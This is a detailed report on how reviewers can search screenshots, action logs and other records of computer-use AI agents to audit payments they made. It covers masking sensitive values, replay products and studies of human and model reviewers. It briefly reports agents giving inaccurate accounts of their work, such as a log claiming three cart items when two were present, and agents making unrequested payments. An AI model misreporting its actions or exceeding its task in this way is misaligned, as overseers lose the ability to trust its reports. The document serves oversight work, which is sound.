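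An ordinary hash gives short values very little protection, because a thief can hash every possible value and see which one matches. At a million hashes a second, a modest rate for a laptop, trying all of the nearly ten million amounts between 0.01 and 99,999.99 takes ten seconds. An eight-digit account number takes at most 100 seconds, and a nine-digit Social Security number at most about 17 minutes. Graphics cards are thousands of times faster.

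Card numbers are longer, but a thief often knows much of the number already. The first six digits usually identify the issuer, and if the masked image shows the last four, only the middle six are missing. That leaves a million combinations. The check digit rules out nine in ten, so the thief has 100,000 to try, which takes a tenth of a second.

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so a thief who has the index but not the key can't test guesses about the original values. The usual method, HMAC, hashes the value together with the key and then hashes the result with the key again. Guessing the key isn't realistic, since a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

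The key has to be stored apart from the index, because a thief who gets both can guess values as easily as if the hashes had no key. Someone with access to the search box can also guess by typing one value after another, so the program should limit the number of searches and log them. Equal values have equal hashes, so even without the key a thief can see that forty payments went to the same account, but not which account.

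Bernstein's *Browser / computer-use adapter (computer_use)* describes an action log that stores a hash of whatever the agent types, so that passwords and other secrets aren't logged as plain text. The documentation doesn't specify whether the hash uses a key, and without one, short values would be easy to guess. The software also stores a screenshot from just before each action. If the agent types an account number and then clicks "Pay", the screenshot from before the click probably shows the number. Hashing the typed text is therefore of little use unless the program also masks the screenshots.

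Misread characters are a bigger problem for hashes than for ordinary text, because one wrong digit changes the whole hash, so comparing hashes can't reveal a near match. To find misread text, the program can also hash likely misreadings of the query and search for those. The British IBAN used earlier, GB29 NWBK 6016 1331 9268 19, contains 16 digits. Replacing one digit at a time with each of its nine alternatives gives 144 variants, which a computer can look up almost instantly. None of the variants passes the IBAN check, so a match with one is probably a misreading of Hartwell's account number, not a different account number.

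The table compares what a reviewer could learn about the payment form, assuming the detector recognises the account number and OCR reads it correctly.

| The reviewer's question | Snapshot dropped | Number masked | Masked, with a keyed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the amount 4,800? | No record | Yes, she can see it | Yes, she can see it |
| Was it Hartwell's account? | No record | Only the last four digits | Confirms or rules it out |
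| If not, whose account was it? | No record | Only the last four digits | Only if she has the right number to try |

A keyed hash is usually the best way to mask card and account numbers in payment records. Amounts are better left readable, because reviewers may need to search a range of them, which hashes don't allow, and an amount on its own rarely identifies anyone. Passwords can be masked without a hash, since reviewers have little reason to search for them.

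A hash is least helpful when the agent has paid an account that nobody recognises. The reviewer can tell that the account wasn't Hartwell's, but she has no other number to check against the hash. An organisation that expects such cases could also keep an encrypted copy of the full number and require a second person's approval to decrypt it.

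## What recordings of AI agents contain and how they can be searched

A computer-use agent that pays a supplier usually leaves an action log as well as images of the screen, and often a copy of the page's structure and the agent's messages about what it was doing. The bank also has a record of the payment. A value missing from one record is often in another. Most products that replay agents' work let a reviewer step through these records but not search the text that was on screen. Software for auditing human administrators has offered such search for years, and some of its makers now sell it for AI agents.

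### The records an agent leaves

Google's *Computer Use* describes a loop in which software sends an agent's model a task and a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type. The software then carries out the action. By saving these exchanges, the software can keep a screen history and an action log with almost no extra work.

The screenshots the model receives can miss an important screen. OpenAI's *Computer use* explains that the model can return several actions at once, and that the software runs them all before capturing the screen again. If one batch clicks on the amount field, types 4800 and presses Enter, the next image may already show the confirmation page, leaving no image of the completed form. Anthropic's models also often take several actions per turn, according to the company's *Computer use tool*. Saving an image before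 and after every action avoids this gap.

The action log contains the exact characters the agent typed, unless the software hashes them. For a click, it may contain only a position, such as (640, 410), which is useless without an image showing what was there.

The log records what the agent typed, which may also differ from what the application received. AI Engineer's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers, describes several ways this can happen. Keystrokes go to whatever has the keyboard focus, so a dialog box that opens at the wrong moment can receive them instead of the form. Typing may add to the text in a field rather than replace it, so if the field held a 0 and the cursor was in front of it, typing 4800 produces 48000. Some web pages lose text typed before they finish loading.

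Many browser recorders save the page's structure, known as the Document Object Model (DOM), and every later change to it, so a player can rebuild the page as it was at any moment in the recording. OpenHands' *Browser Session Recording* and Browserless' *Session Replay* both describe recorders that use rrweb, an open-source library, to do this. The recorded text is exact, but like accessibility text, it can include parts of the page that were never in view, and it omits words inside images. AI Engineer describes a demonstration in which an advertisement's sponsorship label appeared in a screenshot but not in the page data given to an agent, because the label was part of the image.

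Some agents read page text instead of screenshots, and OpenAI offers a separate set of tools for this. If the software logs what those tools return, a reviewer can search the exact text the model received.

The agent's messages are useful for search because they describe its clicks in words. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, stores the agent's reasoning beside a screenshot of each action. A message such as "I'll choose Hartwell from the supplier list" is much easier to search for than the coordinates of a click. But an agent that misreads 4,300 as 4,800 will write 4,800 in its message, so a reviewer should use a match in the messages to find the right moment and then check the screenshot.

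Only the application's own record can show whether it saved a value. A form displays an amount before anyone has submitted it, and even a confirmation may not show that the intended result happened. AI Engineer gives an example from Zendesk, a customer support system, where a ticket shows that a comment exists and a separate event shows that Zendesk generated an email about it, but neither shows that the customer received the email. For a payment, the bank's list of transactions is better evidence than anything on the agent's screen, but it doesn't show which invoice the agent had open or where a wrong account number came from.

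### Where a value appears

How a value got into a form largely determines which record a reviewer has to search. The table assumes the agent uses mouse and keyboard commands.

| How the value got there | Action log | Snapshots | Page structure or accessibility text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent typed it | The exact text | Visible, if an image falls between typing and submission | Usually there, unless the recorder masks input fields |
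| The agent pasted it | Often only the keyboard shortcut | The same as for typing | The same as for typing |
| The agent picked it from a list | A click position or some arrow keys | The chosen item | The chosen item, often with all the others on the list |
| The form was prefilled and the agent left it alone | Nothing | Visible, if that part of the form was in view | Usually there, unless the recorder masks input fields |
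| The page computed it | Nothing | Visible, if in view | Usually there, as ordinary text |

Suppose a bank's payment form is prefilled with the account number from the last payment, and the agent clicks "Pay" without changing it. The action log records only the click. If the number belongs to the wrong supplier, a reviewer won't find the mistake by searching the log for that number.

The log also omits totals that the page computes. If an agent enters a quantity of 12 at a price of 400, the page calculates the total of 4,800. The log contains only the 12 and the 400, so searching it for 4,800 returns nothing.

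A reviewer searching for a pasted value may find its source more easily than its destination. The agent probably copied the value from an invoice or email that may have stayed on screen for some time, while the completed form may have been visible only briefly.

Lists tend to produce false search results. A page that offers both "Hartwell" and "Hartwell Marine" may have both names in its structure, so a search for either name finds the page regardless of which one the agent chose. An agent that uses browser tools instead of a mouse may log the name of the option it selected, which makes it possible to identify the false results.

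A recording of the page structure can hold exact values, but masking can remove them. Cloudflare's *Session recording* covers browsers that the company runs in its data centres and rents to developers. The recorder masks every input field by default, so the replay omits typed, pasted and prefilled values but keeps a total displayed as ordinary text. An action log would supply the typed values but not the prefilled ones.

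The reviewer might still find a prefilled account number in the network record, which Cloudflare provides separately. This record contains the requests the page sent to servers, with their contents where available. If the page sent the form as readable text, the account number and amount should appear there exactly as submitted.

### What agent replay products let a reviewer search

The documentation for the six products below describes no way to search the text on screen. Some of the products store page text that a reviewer could search with other software, and the rest store images or video that would need OCR first.

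Copilot Studio's computer use feature became generally available in May 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). A reviewer opens a run and steps through a replay of its screenshots, beside a list of actions with their types, coordinates and times. She can also see the agent's instructions, the websites and applications it used, and the credentials it signed in with. According to Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation*, the replay and logs show "exactly what the agent saw and did". To search fifty runs for a particular amount, she would have to open each one.

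She can export the session logs and search them as text. Microsoft lists click coordinates among the details logged for each action but doesn't mention typed text, so she may want to check an exported log before relying on it for typed amounts. Administrators can also send run logs to Purview. itelio reproduces a Microsoft notice about another option, in preview from July 2026, that exports records of agents' activity to a monitoring service with its own query language. Both options may help her find the right run, but neither appears to cover the text inside the screenshots.

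Copilot Studio keeps these detailed logs for seven days by default, but administrators can extend or remove this limit. They can also leave screenshots out of the detailed logs to save space, although the agent's basic transcript still includes them. According to a slide in Microsoft's *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio*, only the agent's owner can open the saved screenshots and messages. An independent reviewer would therefore need the owner's help or an exported copy.

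BrowserOS neo records agents that use a browser on the user's own computer. Its audit page has a search box that covers all sessions, with filters for the agent, the website and whether the session succeeded. The documentation doesn't specify which text the search covers. The list of sessions shows each one's title and the tools the agent used, so the search probably covers titles and may not cover the text on the web pages.

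Once the reviewer has found the right session, she sees a list of every command with its arguments, its results and usually a screenshot. Clicking on a step moves the replay to that moment. BrowserOS neo masks only password fields, so the amounts in a payment form should stay readable. It keeps everything in one folder, as a SQLite database and ordinary JPEG images. Someone with a little technical skill could query the database and run OCR on the images, which would make the screen history searchable without help from the developers.

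Cloudflare's viewer has a timeline but no search, though a developer can download the recording as structured text and search that. The search can miss an amount if the page splits it into several elements, as shops do when they show the cents in smaller type. The recording also leaves out canvas elements, which some applications use to draw tables and charts, and content embedded from another site. Online shops often embed their card forms this way. Cloudflare records a session only if the developer requests it at the start. It records for at most two hours and deletes the recording after 30 days.

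Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a similar service. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* describes a viewer where the reviewer can click on a page the agent visited or an action it took to jump to that point in the replay. The reviewer can also inspect each page's structure and network requests. AWS saves the recordings as compressed text files in the customer's own storage, so the customer can decide how long to keep them and could build a text index over them.

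Browserbase, by contrast, records every session as video and is withdrawing its rrweb replays. Its *Session recording (rrweb)* warns that the rebuilt pages aren't always accurate and that some sites, including Salesforce's, may block them. Video is better evidence because it shows the page as it looked. But it has no text to search, so the reviewer has to use OCR, and compression may already have blurred the small digits.

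Upstash also records video, and its timeline marks only the moments when the agent switched tabs. Each recording lasts at most ten minutes and stops after three minutes without activity on screen. If an agent waits five minutes for someone to approve a payment, the payment won't be recorded unless the developer's software has started a new recording. Upstash deletes recordings after 14 days, but users can download them as ordinary video files before then.

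| Product | What the reviewer can search or jump to | How she could search on-screen text |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Steps within a run; exported logs | OCR on the screenshots |
| BrowserOS neo | The list of sessions; steps within a session | OCR on the saved images |
| Cloudflare | A timeline | Text search of the downloaded page structure |
| AWS | Pages and actions within a session | Text search of the stored page structure |
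| Browserbase | A timeline | OCR on the video |
| Upstash | Tab switches | OCR on the video |

These products seem designed mainly for developers who want to know why a run failed. A developer already knows which run that was and mostly needs to see its steps in order. Someone who wants to find which of a thousand runs showed a particular account number needs to search all of them.

### How One Identity Safeguard searches administrators' sessions

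Companies have long had this problem with human administrators. An administrator with full access to a server can read or change almost anything on it, so auditors want a record of what each one did. One Identity Safeguard for Privileged Sessions sits between the administrator's computer and the server and records the connection. It handles text terminals as well as remote desktops, where it uses OCR to read the screen.

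After recording a session, Safeguard extracts the text, splits it at the spaces and adds the pieces to an index. One Identity gives dates and network addresses as examples of text that stays whole. An amount such as 1,249.00 should stay whole too, which avoids the main problem with SQLite's default rule. Safeguard would still split an account number written in groups of four. The index has one entry for each screenshot of a remote desktop and one for each second of a terminal session.

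By default, however, Safeguard indexes only the commands that administrators typed and the titles of the windows they opened. An auditor searching for an amount that appeared in a remote-desktop window will find nothing unless the company has turned on full indexing. The default is much faster, and commands and window titles may well be enough to show that someone opened the payroll program. If a company later needs the rest of the text, One Identity can help it index those sessions again. Safeguard can't do this for recordings made before the company turned on any indexing.

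One Identity warns that full indexing uses a lot of processor time and disk space and could slow the connections that Safeguard is recording, and advises customers to test it first. Safeguard needs 150 to 300 MB of memory to index each remote-desktop recording and 50 to 100 MB for each terminal recording. It processes as many recordings at once as it has processor cores, so eight remote-desktop recordings at once would need 1.2 to 2.4 GB. Companies with many sessions can move indexing to separate Linux machines.

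The company can choose between fast, balanced and accurate OCR. One Identity made "balanced" the default and described the loss of accuracy as minimal, but gave no error rate. Setting the software to a single language improves speed and accuracy. Safeguard normally indexes a session after it ends, but can also start while the session is running, which would suit a company that wants to catch an agent's mistake the same day.

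Safeguard doesn't index text that was on screen for less than a second. This rule loses little in recordings of human administrators, because a person can hardly read anything in that time. But an agent's software can fill in a form and submit it in a fraction of a second if the model sends both actions in one batch. An amount entered in the form might then never reach the index, although the recording should still show it. The completed form is one of the most likely screens to be missed this way. Most others stay up much longer while the agent waits for its model. In one set of tests that AI Engineer cites, planning and reflection took roughly 75% to 94% of an agent's time.

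Safeguard searches in three stages, according to One Identity's guide to version 7.2. It first takes the 3,000 entries that best match the query. It then groups them by session and by the period when the text stayed on screen, so a word visible from 00:00:12 to 00:01:45 takes up one row in the results instead of dozens. Finally, it applies any filters the auditor has chosen, such as connection type.

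Because filtering comes last, a search can return nothing even though the text is in the index. In One Identity's example, the word "root" has 3,100 matches, 3,050 from one type of connection and 50 from another, Telnet. If the Telnet matches rank lowest, the 3,000-match limit excludes all of them, and an auditor who filters for Telnet sees no results. In a terminal, each second a word is visible counts as a separate match, so a word reaches the limit after a total of only 50 minutes on screen. One Identity recommends searching a shorter period. An administrator can also raise the limit from the command line, but then has to look up the matching recordings by hand.

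From a search result, the auditor can open the session's timeline, look at the screenshot and play the video from that point. She can also search within a single session. One Identity's *The search and filter process* explains that in the earlier version 6.0.1, the web page found the sessions that contained a word, but the auditor had to download a recording and open it in a separate player to find the exact place. Screenshots aren't available while a session is still running, or for encrypted recordings if the auditor doesn't have the key.

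Safeguard has most of what a reviewer of agents would need, including a search across all sessions and a way to go directly from a match to the image. According to One Identity's *Privileged Access Management*, the company released a newer version, 9.0, in September 2026, so some of these limits may have changed.

### Session auditing products for AI agents

One Identity's *Safeguard* now includes AI agents among the users whose sessions it records, along with human administrators and automated accounts. One Identity also lists full-text search with OCR as a feature. Since Safeguard records connections, the search should work for an agent that controls a remote desktop through Safeguard. Safeguard wouldn't record an agent that runs in a browser on someone's laptop without such a connection.

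A feature of One Identity's Safeguard may help auditors separate agents' sessions from people's. It analyses behaviour such as typing and mouse movements, and can label a session "scripted" if it seems automated. Auditors can then search for that label. However, One Identity designed the feature before computer-use agents were common, and an agent that pauses between actions might not look like an ordinary script.

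Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, has gone furthest in its public claims. Its *Search user sessions with Optical Character Recognition* advertises a search for any text in recordings of employees' screens, both finished and still in progress. In March 2026 the company launched a product for overseeing AI tools and agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Teramind launches agentic AI visibility and policy platform for AI tools* (2026). Teramind says the product combines screen recording and OCR with full transcripts of what autonomous agents did. Its examples include chat assistants and the coding agent Claude Code. Coding agents do much of their work through commands, so transcripts will often be more useful than OCR for them, though OCR would matter more for an agent that fills in web forms.

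BeyondTrust's *Get started with session management* makes a similar but vaguer claim, that the company's Pathfinder platform records sessions of people and AI agents and lets customers search the logs from one place. The description does not mention on-screen text. HashiCorp added remote-desktop recording to its access management product, Boundary, in version 1.0, but *Boundary 1.0 releases RDP session recording and improved management* describes access for AI agents as a future step.

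Citrix, whose software gives employees remote access to desktops and applications, instead uses a multimodal language model to examine sampled frames of a recording and write a report. According to Citrix's *AI-powered insights for session recording*, the report can list sensitive words, each with the application it appeared in and a timestamp that the reviewer can click to play the video from that point. The reviewer can also describe up to ten kinds of behaviour in ordinary language and have a model look for them.

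This could find things that an exact search would miss, such as a payment the agent made without the required approval. But the reviewer has to choose her keywords before the analysis, so asking a new question about an old recording means running the model again. A text index takes time to build, but she only has to build it once and can then search it any number of times. Citrix also provides only a basic summary for sessions shorter than 15 minutes. The agent recordings that Ko and colleagues used averaged about six minutes, so many agent tasks would be too short for a full report.

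Citrix warns that the behaviours its model reports "are not proof that a behavior did or did not occur", and asks users to verify them. It describes the feature for recordings of human users and doesn't mention agents, but a model that looks only at frames should work much the same on both.

None of these companies appears to have published a test of how often its search finds a value known to have been on an agent's screen. Their statements show that they sell the products for this purpose, but even a small trial would be stronger evidence that the search works.

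## Finding how an agent handled a value, recipient or amount

A reviewer can search the text index and the action log together to narrow hundreds of snapshots to the few that show what an agent did with one payment. This works well for a value she already has in mind. To catch a wrong amount or recipient she didn't expect, she needs a list of everything the agent submitted.

### A constructed example: one payment out of twelve

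In this invented example, an agent pays twelve supplier invoices through a bank's website in 40 minutes. A recorder takes a snapshot every five seconds, for a total of 480. The agent's software also saves one before and one after each of the agent's 144 actions, which adds 288. The reviewer has these 768 snapshots and an action log, and she wants to check the payment of $1,249.00 to Hartwell.

She first lists the forms the amount could take. A person or a website might write 1249, 1249.00, 1,249 or 1,249.00, with or without a dollar sign, and some software stores amounts in cents, as 124900. If the index keeps amounts in a standard form, one search covers nearly all of these. With SQLite's default splitting rule she needs three:

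| Search | Hits in the action log | Snapshots found |
|---|---|---|
| 1249 | 1 | 9 |
| 1,249 | 0 | 39 |
| 124900 | 0 | 0 |

The bank's payment form shows the amount as the agent typed it, without a comma, so only the first search finds the form. If she had searched only for 1,249.00, as written on the invoice, she would have got 39 results and missed the screen where the agent entered the amount.

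She then merges the 49 hits into episodes. Two hits belong to the same episode if they come from the same page and are no more than ten seconds apart. A click that submits a form always ends an episode, because otherwise two identical payments in quick succession could look like one. This leaves seven episodes, which she sorts by what happened to the amount:

| Start | Screen | Hits | What happened to the amount |
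|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | List of the twelve invoices | 7 | Shown |
| 10:13:25 | Hartwell's invoice | 12 | Shown |
| 10:14:50 | Payment form | 9, plus the log entry | Entered |
| 10:15:25 | Review page with a "Confirm" button | 4 | Submitted |
| 10:15:40 | "Payment accepted" page | 4 | Confirmed |
| 10:27:10 | Another supplier's invoice, with one item at $1,249.00 | 6 | Shown |
| 10:39:30 | The bank's list of the day's payments | 6 | Confirmed |

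An amount is "shown" if it was on screen and nothing suggests that the agent used it. It is "entered" if the agent put it into a field, "submitted" if it was on the form or review page when the agent sent the payment, and "confirmed" if the website then reported the payment as accepted.

The on-screen text alone can't separate these categories, whether the hit is on a review page or a list of suppliers. The review page at 10:15:25 counts as submitted only because the log records a click on "Confirm" while it was open. If the agent had clicked "Back", the four snapshots would have contained the same text, but the agent would have sent nothing.

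The agent's own messages don't prove what it did either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check the work of a computer-use agent. In one session, the agent's log recorded that it had added three items to a food order, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two items in the cart.

The reviewer therefore opens the snapshots from just before and just after three actions: typing the amount, clicking "Continue" and clicking "Confirm". These six images show the empty field, the amount entered next to Hartwell's account number, the review page and the bank's acceptance. Skipping this step would be risky. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two AI models judge 150 agent runs with and without screenshots. Removing the screenshots changed 12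 of one model's verdicts and 13 of the other's.

Finally, she downloads the bank's record herself, rather than reading it off the agent's screen, and looks for exactly one debit of $1,249.00 to Hartwell's account. If there are two, the agent paid twice. If there are none, the bank may have rejected the payment after accepting the form.

She has narrowed her search from 768 snapshots to 48, then to seven episodes, six images and one line in the bank's record. To check a recipient instead of an amount, she would follow the same steps with the account number. This is safer than using the name, because a fraudster can give an account any name.

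### When the right amount hides a wrong payment

Suppose the agent typed 12490.00 and paid Hartwell $12,490.00. The same searches still find the list of invoices, Hartwell's invoice and the other supplier's invoice, for a total of 25 snapshots in three episodes. The reviewer sees the correct amount, $1,249.00, next to Hartwell's name. If she only wanted to know whether that amount appeared in the recording, she will probably move on.

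Sorting the hits could help her notice the mistake, because all three episodes are "shown" and none is "entered", "submitted" or "confirmed". A missing category could also mean that OCR misread the form, so she would have to open the form to check. The mistake is easier to overlook if the index matches parts of numbers. The search then also returns the nine snapshots of the form, because 12490.00 contains 1249, and a highlighted 1249 in the amount field looks much like the right answer.

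Errors of this kind are hard to see because the steps around them are correct. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a recording of 115 steps in two graphics programs. The instructions asked for a logo with a triangle, but the person who made the recording drew a pentagon, then recoloured and exported the logo as requested. A search for the colour or the file name would have found the expected text even though the shape was wrong.

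### Listing everything the agent submitted

A better way to catch a wrong payment is to start from the agent's actions. A program finds every action in the log that could submit something, such as clicking "Pay", "Send" or "Confirm", or pressing Enter in a form. It then lists every amount and recipient in the last snapshot before each action. The reviewer compares this list with the instructions.

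In the example, the agent clicked "Confirm" twelve times. Each review page shows the payment, a fee and the account balance, so the program finds 36 amounts and 12 recipients. It uses the labels on the page to pick out the 12 payments. Eleven match their invoices. In the fifth row, the amount on screen is $12,490.00 but the amount on the invoice is $1,249.00, so the reviewer opens that one. She found the error without having to guess which wrong amount the agent might have entered.

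The list also shows payments that nobody asked for, as extra rows. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to judge agents' runs. The system writes criteria from the task before looking at the run, but these can't cover everything that might go wrong, such as the agent buying a warranty along with the product. A separate pass therefore looks only for actions the user didn't request.

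Every submit action needs a row, even if there is no usable snapshot, so that the reviewer knows to look elsewhere for the details. The instructions should come from the company's approved invoices, not from the agent's screen. If someone had altered Hartwell's invoice in the agent's inbox, the payment would still match the altered version.

For payments, it makes sense to compare the bank's record with the approved invoices before looking at any snapshots. Checking the twelve debits against the twelve invoices would reveal the $12,490.00 at once, without OCR. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic ways of scoring 120 completed tasks. Programs that inspected the application's final state agreed with human judges on 113 tasks, while a language model that read the agent's actions and screenshots agreed on 95.

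Such checks give wrong verdicts when they test the wrong thing. Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs, all of which an automatic check had scored as failures. None of the 24 verdicts from checks on specific records in a business application was wrong, but 10 of the 57 from checks on the state of a whole computer were, mostly because the checks rejected solutions their designers hadn't foreseen. A payment to one account for one amount leaves little room for unforeseen solutions, so the bank's record should be reliable.

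The list of submitted values is most useful when no such record is available, for instance when an agent fills in a form on another company's website. It also helps explain an error that the bank's record reveals. The bank's record can show that Hartwell got $12,490.00, but only the recording can show whether the agent mistyped the amount or copied it from somewhere.

### How to read an empty result

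Suppose Hartwell has closed an old bank account, and the reviewer wants to be sure that the agent didn't use it. She searches for the old account number and finds nothing. She hopes this means the agent never used it, but there are five other explanations:

| Possible cause | What she can check |
|---|---|
| It never happened | The bank's record contains no payment to the account |
| No snapshot captured it | Gaps in the snapshot times; submit actions with no snapshot just before them |
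| OCR misread it | Likely misreadings of the number; lines with low OCR confidence on the payment pages |
| The index split it differently | The number with and without spaces; each group of digits alone |
| A filter removed it | Notes of dropped or masked snapshots; any filter or limit on the search itself |
| It was off screen | The action log, the accessibility text or page structure, and the network record |

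*WindowsWorld* (2026), a test of agents that use several Windows applications, found two of these causes when it compared a model's judgments with two people's on 518 intermediate steps. The model sometimes accepted a step that looked successful in the list of actions although another window covered the result. It also rejected steps where the agent had reached the right state but then minimised or switched windows, so the screenshot no longer showed that state.

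The most useful check is to search for text she knows was on screen. The agent paid twelve accounts, and all twelve numbers should have appeared on review pages like the one she is worried about, so she searches for each. If she finds only nine, her search misses about a quarter of the account numbers on these pages, and the empty result for the old account is much weaker evidence that it never appeared.

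Finding all twelve is encouraging but doesn't prove that the search is reliable. If the search missed 22% of account numbers, it would still find all twelve about 5% of the time (0.78¹²). To rule out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence, she would have to find about 300 known numbers without a miss. She can collect these from earlier runs on the same website. The known values should also resemble the one she is looking for, because a search that finds an amount in large type on a confirmation page may still miss an account number in small grey type.

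How much an empty result should reassure her depends on this rate. Suppose she thought there was a 5% chance that the agent had used the old account. If the search would have found the number 80% of the time, an empty result lowers the chance to

0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

A recorder that captures the screen every five seconds catches a two-second notice 40% of the time. If the number would have appeared only in such a notice, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance only from 5% to about 3%, so she has learned very little.

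She won't be able to answer every question. Dong and colleagues couldn't settle 5 of their 150 runs, even with the screenshots. When she can't settle a question, she should record the answer as unknown, because readers could easily mistake "no evidence that the agent used the account" for a finding that it didn't.

### How well people review agents' work

People who review an agent's finished work seem to miss about half of its errors, even in short experiments where they know their job is to check. The last of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is the closest to the worked example. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether an agent had correctly answered questions such as how much a family would save with annual museum passes. They had about five minutes for each answer, and could see the agent's messages and screenshots and use the web.

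For half the answers, participants also had a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item took them to the relevant text and screenshot, with the evidence highlighted. This is similar to opening a search result, except that the researchers had chosen the evidence.

| | Ordinary display | With linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
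| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgments came from participants no longer rejecting good answers. The checklist made people faster and more confident but no better at catching errors, though twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

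This may be partly because the checklist repeated the agent's account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist marked it as met. A search for the correct amount could mislead a reviewer in the same way, by taking her straight to evidence that matches what she expects. In the second of the three studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

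Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar overconfidence among 36 people who supervised a coding agent. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects that the built-in checks didn't detect in the agent's programs. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They may have spent the extra time working more carefully, fixing what they found, or both.

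Participants' alertness also seemed to fade quickly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the drop is a bad sign for anyone who has to check a long series of runs when most of them are correct.

More time doesn't necessarily help. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people 48 difficult questions each, along with answers from GPT-4 that were right 75% of the time, and asked them to research each question for about 20 minutes. Participants became more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. They ended up 73% to 74% accurate, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. The questions were about law, surgery and an invented language, and checking those answers is much harder than checking whether two amounts match.

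People do better when they only have to look something up. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people factual questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. With a clearer display of the agent's record, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%. Some of the gain in accuracy came from one participant who scored only 50% with the older display. Participants knew what to look for and were guided to the right part of the display, so the study measured how fast they could find a fact they were asked about, not whether they would notice an unexpected one.

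### How well models review agents' work

Human review is slow, so many developers use AI models instead. Reviewers for the benchmark by Lù and colleagues spent 212.5 hours checking 850 recordings of computer work, or 15 minutes each. The benchmark tests whether models can tell a correct recording from one made for a slightly different instruction. People made the recordings in pairs, one for each of two similar instructions, so swapping the instructions makes each recording a plausible but wrong result.

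On the harder recordings, the best model, GPT-5.5, rejected 90.0% of the wrong ones and accepted 71.8% of the correct ones. At these rates, if 20 of 1,000 runs contained an error, the model would flag 18 of them, along with about 276 correct runs. Checking the 294 flagged runs at 15 minutes each would take about 74 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000, but would miss two of the runs with errors. Newer models would probably do better.

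Letting a model choose which screenshots to open, as a reviewer does with a search, helped one model and hurt another. GPT-5.5's average accuracy on correct and wrong recordings rose from 68.6% to 80.9% when it could inspect the files with tools instead of receiving the whole recording at once. With the same change, the smaller Qwen 3.6 27B dropped from 77.6% to 70.4%.

*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports much better results for a model that judges agents' runs in 16 applications. Human annotators agreed that 475 of the 480 runs it accepted were full successes, and they disagreed with 25 of its 480 rejections. The tests differ greatly in difficulty. Lù and colleagues chose their harder recordings because three other models often misjudged them, and all their wrong recordings showed competent work on the wrong task. The five runs that the model wrongly accepted in *CUA-Universe* were all partial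 successes. A run with eleven correct payments and one wrong one would also be a partial success.

The system by Rosset and colleagues works most like the reviewer in the example. For each requirement, it scores every screenshot for relevance and examines the most relevant ones, relying on the screenshots over the agent's claims. It wrongly accepted 1% to 8% of failed runs, while two earlier systems wrongly accepted at least 22% and at least 45%. This suggests that looking for evidence on each requirement separately helps, though the system differed from the earlier ones in other ways, including the model it used.

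### An experiment to test text search

None of these studies tested whether text search over an agent's snapshots helps reviewers. Ko and colleagues scored only the search results, not the conclusions people draw from them.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could record an agent paying invoices on a copy of a bank's website and plant one error in each of half the runs: a wrong amount, an old account number, a second payment of the same invoice, or a payment nobody requested. Each reviewer would check some runs with a replay alone, some with a replay and text search, and some with both and a list of the submitted values. The researchers would record each reviewer's correct detections, false alarms, time and confidence. For every empty search, they would also record whether the value was really absent.

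Swapping instructions, as Lù and colleagues did, would be an easy way to produce faulty runs, but it wouldn't recreate the $12,490.00 payment. The invoice on screen would match the wrong payment, so a search for the right amount would find nothing. The researchers would have to make the agent enter a wrong amount while the correct invoice was on screen.

In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reviewers with only a replay found 54% of the errors. If reviewers in a new test did the same, and a search raised this to 75%, the test would need about 80 judgments of faulty runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Forty people could provide them by checking two faulty runs with each method. With as many correct runs mixed in, each person would check twelve runs, which would take three hours at 15 minutes per run.

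A second task could test search across many runs. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) had five people search sets of 25 coding-agent runs for specified events, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. A similar task could give payment reviewers fifty runs and ask them to find the one that used the old account. Text search should have its clearest advantage here, since reviewers would otherwise have to replay the runs one by one.

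The runs where the agent paid the wrong amount would be the most informative. Search would probably help people find the Hartwell payment faster, but it might make them less likely to notice that the agent paid $12,490.00, because they would first see an invoice with the right amount.
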